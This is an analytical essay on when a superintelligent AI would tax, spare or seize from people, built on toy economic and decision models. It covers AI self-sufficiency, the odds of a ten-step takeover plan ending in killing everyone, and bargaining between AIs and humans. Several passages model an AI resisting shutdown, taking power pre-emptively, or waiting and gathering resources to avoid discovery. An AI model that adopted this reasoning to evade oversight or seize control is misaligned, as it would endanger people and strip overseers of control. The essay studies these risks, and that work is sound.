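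In the first case, a government can still punish the machine, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power, but the government also loses something by doing so. If people lose 10 from a theft and would lose 6 by punishing it, they will punish it, so a machine that expects this buys the zinc instead of stealing it. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft. A machine could exploit this by stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing. People might punish an early theft at a loss to discourage later ones, but the model doesn't include this because this case has only one round.

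In the second case, the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong machines rule the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. It may therefore prefer to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. It skims if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the machine gets in the year it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is what it gets each year by skimming. δ is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the machine skims as long as it values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain now.

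In the third case, people have nowhere else to go, because the machines collude or one of them dominates the rest. The machine is then like Olson's stationary bandit. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce, so a patient machine taxes them instead.

The same inequality is the condition for both taxing and skimming, so an impatient machine would take everything in either case. Having somewhere else to go mostly helps people afterwards, when they can live under a rival that takes less.

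Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against giving AIs only short-term goals, which some safety researchers have proposed to make them less likely to seek power. If an AI with short-term goals gained power anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything. He also suggests that a machine might limit itself, perhaps by fixing its tax rate, so that people feel safe enough to produce more, but nobody could hold it to that limit.

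In the fourth case, the machine has only one chance to take the zinc, perhaps because several machines have weak control over the same people. It has no reason to protect future output. Thompson borrows his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The machine can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so people produce only what they need for themselves unless the machine pays them in advance. If the zinc is worth 10 to the machine on delivery and ignoring people is worth 8, the machine pays as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. If the wait reduces the value by more than that, the machine ignores them and they stay poor.

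This is the least convincing of the four cases. In the model, the machine cannot force people to produce the zinc or take back its payment once they have produced it. A machine that no government can punish could probably do both. Thompson does discuss slavery, and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for its slaves if this increased what it could take from them. That may be right, but most people would still consider such slavery a catastrophe.

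He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly threaten to punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine gives too little weight to the future. But concern for the future would restrain the machine only if it also needed what people produce.

### When the agent no longer needs people

The main objection to Thompson is that automation could end this need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people produce 1 a year when nobody takes anything from them. An agent can seize everything, which yields 1 once, or take half of what people make each year, which halves output, as in the tax example, and yields 0.25 a year. If the agent values a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year, all the yearly gains together are worth 0.25 / (1 − δ). This is more than 1, and the agent therefore leaves people something, only if δ is above 0.75.

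That doesn't take much patience. Someone who would lend money at 5 percent interest but no lower values a gain next year at about 95 percent of the same gain today. But the agent must also expect to stay in power. If it has a 30 percent chance of losing control each year, next year's gain is worth at most 70 percent to it, however long it might live, so it seizes everything. Olson made a similar point about human dictators, who confiscate more when they expect a short reign. Resistance that threatens an agent without stopping it could therefore make it more destructive.

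Now suppose the agent can produce x a year without people, using the same land, mines and power stations. Seizing everything then yields 1 in the first year and x in every later year.

| What the agent can produce without people | Taxing pays better if next year's gain is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% of this year's |
| 0.10 | 83% |
| 0.20 | 94% |
| 0.24 | 99% |
| 0.25 or more | Never pays better |

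When x is 0.25 or more, the agent always gains more by seizing everything than by taxing people, however patient it is, because it does at least as well without them in every future year. This threshold is surprisingly low. At x = 0.25, seizing everything eliminates three-quarters of the world's output, but the agent still comes out ahead because taxes never brought it more than a quarter.

The result assumes that the agent and people compete for the same resources. If the agent could produce x somewhere else without disturbing anyone, it could also collect taxes, and the required patience would stay at 75 percent.

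On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra names three stages of this independence. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they could produce anything there without people. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if people left. In the illustration, the restraint ends when removing people would still cut output by 75 percent, which is well short of supremacy. Cotra thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, but in every major sector of the economy, removing people would still reduce output to zero. Farms, for example, have far more machinery than in the year 1000, but all of it would stand idle without people.

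One of Thompson's two replies to the objection is comparative advantage, the principle that even somebody who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Suppose an hour of the machine's computing could produce either 100 units of zinc or an invention worth 1,000, while a person produces one unit of zinc an hour. The machine gains more by working on inventions and letting people produce the zinc. But it could also build more machines. If the land and energy that support a miner could support a robot that produces more, the machine gains by replacing the miner.

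*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that trade would keep the two sides connected. In its model of how money circulates among people and AI agents, the less capable side ends up buying nothing from much more powerful agents, so it gets no economic benefit from them. The result concerns voluntary trade, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if it could take things without trading.

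Thompson's other reply is about a machine that needs nothing from people. He expects it to have little reason to steal, but a machine that mines its own zinc may also want the zinc under people's houses. He says it might still do great harm as a side effect of its work, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would have to offer something that it wanted and couldn't take.

### How close machines are to self-sufficiency

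AI Impacts, a research group, argues that a machine that killed everybody today would probably doom itself. People run and repair the electricity grid, and the processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years. If each processor lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would fail within three years and all within six, though the power would probably fail much sooner.

One reader complained that the argument overlooked obvious partial solutions. A machine that ran a tenth of its chips at a time and stored the rest as spares might last sixty years instead of six, if stored chips don't deteriorate. Solar panels could supply some power without fuel. But something would still have to replace the broken parts, and eventually the machine would need new chips.

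Making chips may be the hardest part. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries in the supply chain, so the agent would have to keep specialised factories running on at least two continents or rebuild them. Much of the knowledge is also not written down, because engineers learn it from one another on the job.

Opinions differ widely on how long this dependence will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance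 that it never happens.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable system could work out the rest by trial and error.

AI Impacts expects a careful machine to practise such skills before relying on them, and thinks people would detect this more easily than a lie about its goals. People would probably notice a machine running a chip factory, but they might have assigned it that work. Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that Samsung plans to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with AI agents supervising humanoid robots.

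The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of factory robots rose by 9 percent in 2025. But people still do much of the work that changes from day to day, such as climbing a telephone pole or threading a cable through a crawl space. Humanoid robots might take over some of it, because they can use buildings and tools designed for people.

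Humanoid robots are still few, though counts differ. The research firm IDC estimates that makers shipped nearly 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Sellers (2026), *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. About 30 percent, or roughly 7,500, went into real work. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a much higher figure for China alone, from a Chinese industry group. For 2025, IDC counted about 18,500, while Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives a lower count that excludes consumer and military robots.

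The humanoid robots already at work do simple jobs slowly. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots succeed slightly more than 98 percent of the time. At exactly 98 percent, a robot working without a break would fail about every half hour, and someone would have to deal with it. According to the article, humanoids probably won't take on more technical work in car plants, such as assembling wiring, for at least eight years.

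Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made more than 30 million by the end of 2035, roughly when Cotra expects self-sufficiency. That growth is close to IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 in 2030. But this comparison assumes that each robot can do a person's job and keeps working. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If nobody could repair such robots, makers would have to build about 1.6 billion a year to keep 30 million working. At the same growth rate, output would reach that level around 2041.

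Expanding physical industry also takes longer than copying software. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that even with a perfect design, a company would need years to produce millions of robots.

An agent might fill the gap with people. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a superintelligence coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Cotra asked whether a thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough to sustain an AI population. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the work is spread over the world and a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. The number matters because an agent might manage to bribe or threaten a thousand people, as a dictator does with a small coalition, but tens of millions would have far more power to refuse.

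So machines are nowhere near self-sufficient today, and x in the illustration is still zero. The evidence from factories supports Lee's doubts about hands and repairs, at least for the next few years. It is much weaker evidence against Cotra's forecast, which assumes that AI will become far more intelligent while companies automate physical work. She also allows for a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny self-copying machines, and factory data is of little use in judging that route.

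### A ruler's own mistakes

An encompassing interest restrains a ruler only if he knows what harm he is doing. In 1958, Chinese officials competed to send Mao good news about the harvest, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from villages based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy the next year, Mao dismissed him.

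*So you've taken over the world* is a thought experiment about how power damages judgement. In it, the head of an AI project has seized control of the world, supposedly to avert a disaster, and must decide what to do next. The essay treats this as something that should never happen, but takes the ruler's problems seriously.

The ruler has become a single point of failure. A stroke that left them alive but irrational could ruin everybody's future. If the risk of such a breakdown is 1 percent a year, it is 33 percent over 40 years. A machine could keep backups of itself, but they wouldn't help with a mistake that all the copies already shared.

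Good advice also becomes harder to get, because people who fear the ruler may hide what they think. Suppose 30 percent of the ruler's plans are bad. A secure adviser notices 80 percent of the bad plans, objects to them, and never objects to a good one. If she doesn't object to a plan, the chance that it is bad falls to about 8 percent. A frightened adviser notices just as many bad plans but objects to only one in ten of those, so if he doesn't object, the chance is still about 28 percent. If ten such advisers judge the plan independently and none objects, the chance is still about 16 percent.

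The ruler could ask an AI instead, but *So you've taken over the world* points out that an AI with an excellent record in technology and strategy may be much less reliable about what the ruler ought to do. It may also be unclear whether people would keep control of a more advanced system.

The essay recommends that the ruler choose a council on the first day, with a short constitution, arrange for it to take charge within a month unless the ruler changes the plan, and avoid commitments that nobody could later reverse. The timing is difficult because giving up power in a hurry risks serious mistakes, but every day of holding it adds to the harm.

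To get honest advice, the ruler would have to protect some advisers even from the ruler's own anger. Those advisers could then also plot against the ruler safely, which may be why so few dictators have had advisers with that much protection.

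## The odds of the whole plan and whether to attempt it

A ruler's mistakes matter only if the agent has already taken power. To do that, it must succeed at every stage of the plan, and before it starts, it must decide whether what it could gain is worth risking what it already has.

### Mowshowitz's ten steps

Mowshowitz's thought experiment about a known superintelligence loose on the internet, with no new science or self-improvement, comes with a complete plan. The machine is cleverer and much faster than people, can copy itself, and wants everyone dead. In general terms, it would:

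1. get money and other resources
2. get people to act for it, for pay or for other reasons
3. use these to get things done in the world
4. stop rival superintelligences from existing
5. build up more power
6. repeat the earlier steps as needed
7. avoid a shutdown once people notice it
8. have its human supporters take control
9. automate the infrastructure it needs
10. kill everyone.

In 2023 Mowshowitz polled Twitter users on each step of the plan. He told them to assume the earlier steps had worked, then asked whether the next one had a chance of success above 90 percent, between 50 and 90 percent, or below 50 percent. For stopping rival superintelligences, 43.7 percent put the chance above 50 percent and 48.6 percent put it below. For the whole plan, 34.1 percent thought the machine would probably succeed and 49.1 percent thought it probably would not.

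The respondents were readers of Mowshowitz who chose to answer, and he called the sample biased. The percentages are shares of respondents, so a vote of 34.1 percent doesn't mean that the plan has a 34.1 percent chance.

Mowshowitz noticed that multiplying the results for the ten steps would give much worse odds than respondents gave the whole plan. He concluded that mostly the same people, about 30 percent of the total, doubted each of the last five steps. But even the most confident respondents may have overestimated the whole plan's odds. Somebody who gave each step a 91 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had worked, would have picked the top answer ten times. Multiplying those ten chances gives 39 percent, so that person should have expected the plan to fail.

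### Combining the steps

If ten independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of working, all ten work 11 percent of the time. But the steps of this plan aren't independent, because an agent with great ability would be better at nearly all of them.

Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the agent is extremely able and succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, and a 25 percent chance that it is mediocre and succeeds at each step 23 percent of the time. Any one step still has an 80 percent chance of success. The whole plan now works 68 percent of the time, because the able agent nearly always completes it. Success at the first step makes it more likely that the agent is the able kind, so the chance of success at the second step rises from 80 to 94 percent.

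Alternative routes also raise the overall odds. If the agent had a second independent plan with the same odds, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise from 11 to 20 percent. A second way of doing each step would help far more, since each step would then have a 96 percent chance of success.

| Ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance at the first try | Chance that the whole plan works |
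|---|---|
| One plan with independent steps | 11% |
| Two complete, independent plans | 20% |
| Two independent ways of doing each step | 66% |
| One plan whose steps depend on the agent's ability, as above | 68% |

These gains disappear if the first failure exposes the agent and people stop it before it can try again. Routes may also share a step, just as the agent's proxies might all have needed the same crisis. If every route requires the agent to stop its rivals, its overall chance of success can't exceed its chance of stopping them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that blocking an essential step makes that route less dangerous. It adds that defenders have to look for other routes, and for weaknesses that several routes share, before they can claim that the overall risk has fallen.

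In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Their product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes to each premise would be enough for an increase of that size. Raising the first five numbers by 15 percent each, so that 40 percent becomes 46 percent, doubles the product.

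### Detailed stories and missing plans

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave higher odds, although the break happens in every future where both events happen. The invasion made the break seem more likely by supplying a reason for it.

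Stories about machines taking over carry the same risk. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked readers how an AI on an internet-connected computer could plausibly gain control of physical resources. One reader replied that this was a request for scary stories, because it set no limits on technology, energy or motives. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the phone, takes over the accounts of every large company and then rules the world.

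The parody shows a weakness in many of these stories, which give the agent a future technology and leave everyone else in the present. Calculators did make arithmetic easy, but everybody got them, so no single machine gained power from it. A story needs to explain why others wouldn't catch up before the agent could use its technology.

But, as with the feats in Yudkowsky's quiz, failing to think of a winning plan doesn't show that none exists. A weak chess player can't say how the world champion will beat him, but he can still predict that he'll lose, because champions have beaten a great many weak players. There is no such record of superintelligences trying to take over the world, so the chess comparison can't be used to estimate the odds that one would succeed.

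Mowshowitz also worried that if he offered a concrete plan modest enough for sceptics to accept, they might conclude that it was the best a superintelligence could do. Refuting that plan would then feel like refuting the whole idea.

### When an attempt pays

So far the odds have been those of an observer. The agent also has to compare an attempt with what it could have without one. Let S be the value it places on success, F the value of failure and B the value of the best peaceful alternative. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, its average value is q × S + (1 − q) × F. This is more than B when:

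q > (B − F) / (S − F)

Suppose the agent values success (S) at 100, failure (F) at 0 and not trying (B) at 20. It should then attempt the plan only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If people treated it better and raised B to 50, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. If they instead made failure worse, lowering F to −100, the threshold would be 60 percent even with B still at 20.

Carlsmith's later essay on what would make an AI seek power uses the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to live abroad under a false name. He asks how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. With invented numbers, suppose her present life is worth 20 to her, success is worth 50 after she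 allows for her conscience and life on the run, and failure is worth −40. The theft is then worth attempting only if her chance of success is above about 67 percent, so an even chance isn't enough.

An overwhelmingly strong machine would face a much simpler choice. Carlsmith points out that if it could easily take over in many different ways, it would hardly have to consider failure and could choose a way that its scruples allowed. It would need only a slight preference for having the power. Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power covers much the same case. But when success is uncertain, showing that power would be useful to a machine is not nearly enough to show that it would try to take it.

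Much then depends on B, and people disagree about it. One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that such an AI would value its best harmless alternative at very close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people probably couldn't commit to sharing with it. If B were 1 in the first example, the threshold would be 1 percent. That guess may be too pessimistic for a machine that wants something people can cheaply provide, such as computing time for its own project, though it is more plausible for one that wants all the computing there is.

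### The fear of shutdown and the value of waiting

A machine that expects people to switch it off also has a low B. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a machine that earns a fixed reward in every period until people shut it down. It can instead accept a one-time loss to take over, after which people can never shut it down. If it values a reward in the next period at 99 percent of the same reward now, and people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward. Taking over is worth 99, minus the loss. So the machine takes over unless the loss is about 49 periods' reward or more.

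Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes it look more attractive than it would be for most agents. The model is easy to extend, though. If the takeover costs nothing to try but leaves the machine with nothing when it fails, the threshold formula applies again:

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
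| 10% | 9% |

Making shutdown more likely therefore gives a cooperative machine more reason to rebel. People can reduce this effect by shutting down only machines that misbehave, because cooperating then lowers a machine's risk of shutdown.

In Saklakov's model an agent should take over at once or never, because its situation doesn't change. In reality the odds change, and an agent whose chance is already above the threshold may still do better to wait. For example, the agent with S = 100, F = 0 and B = 20 might have a 25 percent chance of success now, rising by five percentage points a year. If there is also a 10 percent risk each year that people discover and stop it, it does best to wait four or five years. Its overall chance of avoiding discovery and then succeeding is then about 30 percent. After that, the yearly improvement no longer makes up for the risk of discovery.

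One reader of the request for takeover mechanisms asked why a machine wouldn't take 50 or even 500 years to gain power. Even if its risk of exposure were only 1 percent a year, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of staying hidden for 500 years.

An agent may want to use the time to collect resources, which would give it more options. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that adding options never lowers the best result an agent can expect, provided that acquiring them uses up nothing and leaves the old options as good as they were. Collecting resources, however, takes time and may provoke a response. If the agent above bought a dozen data centres, its chance of success might rise from 15 to 30 percent. But if there were a 40 percent chance that the purchases alarmed people into stopping it first, an attempt would be worth 18 on average, less than the 20 it could have had by staying quiet.

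### Agents that dislike risk

An agent that dislikes gambling needs a higher chance of success to justify the attempt. If it values outcomes by their square root, 100 is worth 10 to it and 20 is worth about 4.5, so it needs about a 45 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent for a risk-neutral agent.

That protection weakens as the prize grows. If the value an agent gets from resources grows without limit, even at a falling rate, the agent will accept poor odds for a large enough prize. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion differs because the value it can get from resources has a ceiling. Its attitude to a gamble also doesn't depend on how much it already has. In the last column, the value of x is 1 − e^(−0.01x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. In every column, failure is worth 0 and the peaceful alternative yields 20.

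| Prize for success | Threshold, risk-neutral | Threshold, square root | Threshold, constant absolute risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 45% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 1 million | 0.002% | 0.4% | 18% |

People could raise the last agent's threshold to 95 percent by paying it 300, whether the prize was 10,000 or the whole world. To do the same with a risk-neutral agent, they would have to pay it 95 percent of the prize. This is why some researchers want to make AIs risk-averse. If an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, people could still afford to buy its cooperation.

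In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this attitude into four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as if the description were in its prompt. A model with the intended attitude should value a coin flip for $100 at about $38, and so prefer a sure $40. It should still prefer a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

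The training worked, though unevenly. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models that had practised on the original format. For Gemma, practising on the original format worked at least as well as the character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down good bets in a test of its calibration, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. This greater impatience could be a problem, given Thompson's warning that an impatient machine has less reason to leave people anything.

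The results on how models answer questions about money and other stakes are encouraging, but the choices were hypothetical. A model that turns down a gamble in a test might accept one when it has a real chance of power. Dhoot and colleagues also tested systems much weaker than the agents in these thought experiments.

### Bargaining

Paying an agent to cooperate is a way of bargaining with it, and both sides can gain from a bargain because fighting destroys things they could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon used this argument in 1995 to ask why states ever go to war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies it to AIs and people with conflicting goals and roughly equal power.

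Suppose the machine and people dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that and leave the rest to the winner. If the machine has a 30 percent chance of winning, war is worth 24 to the machine and 56 to people. Any peaceful division that gives the machine between 24 and 44 is better than war for both.

A bargain can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the machine puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, it will demand at least 48, but people who still put that chance at 30 percent will offer at most 44. In this example, no deal is possible once the machine's estimate is more than 25 percentage points above theirs.

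Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Nobody has fought such a war, scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and people who are used to treating AIs as tools may not take one seriously as an opponent. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. Better measurement of what AIs can do would help if both sides believed the results.

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose people and a machine divide resources worth 100 in each of two years. The winner of a war in the first year would take both years' resources, but the war would destroy a fifth of them. The machine has a 10 percent chance of winning this year and will have a 90 percent chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 90 percent of the remaining 160, or 144. If they make peace, the machine may let them have everything this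 year, but next year it will demand at least 72, the amount it could then expect from a war. People would get at most 128 over the two years, so they attack now.

Both sides would gain if the machine could bind itself to take only 40 next year. People would then get 160, and the machine would get 40 rather than the 16 it could expect from war. But nothing would make the machine keep its promise once it is strong. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival grew stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues by the same reasoning that one country might attack another to stop it from developing a superintelligence first.

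Goldstein therefore suggests capping how fast AIs improve. If a cap kept the machine's chance of winning next year to 50 percent, people could get as much as 160 from peace and would have no reason to attack. He also suggests more trade with AIs, a place for them in democratic politics, and perhaps a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The territory is meant to help limit any war, because human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI with no cities has nothing similar for people to spare.

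Some of these remedies could backfire. Property and territory make peace more valuable to an AI, but they also give it resources to fight with. If such a gift raised the value of peace from 20 to 30, and the agent used it to raise its chance of success from 15 to 35 percent, the agent would switch from keeping the peace to attacking.

Goldstein acknowledges that the analysis also stops applying when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. In his model, a machine that is certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting has almost no reason to accept less than everything. Bargaining is therefore mainly useful while the machine can still lose.

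### Promises that others can believe

An off switch is especially hard to bargain over, because whoever controls it gains power over the other side. A machine that accepts one has to trust people not to use it once they have what they wanted, while people who give one up have to trust the machine. In Saklakov's model, if the machine would lose nothing by taking over, people who know this have a reason to shut it down first, so peace can't last. But his machine's reason for taking over is its fear of shutdown, so it would prefer to cooperate if people could guarantee never to switch it off. That guarantee would leave people with no protection if they had misjudged the machine.

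Humans usually make promises believable with contracts, hostages or a reputation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes another way an AI might make its commitments verifiable, which is to have its internal workings examined with special tools. People could then check whether the machine meant to keep a promise without waiting to see if it did. The check would have to be reliable even if the machine had a strong reason to defeat it, and it would have to remain valid after the machine changed or built a successor.

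The machine would have no comparable way to examine people. A government might sincerely offer it computing power and legal protection, and the next government could withdraw both. An offer backed by several governments, or by a court that controlled what was promised, would be harder to withdraw but would take longer to agree on.
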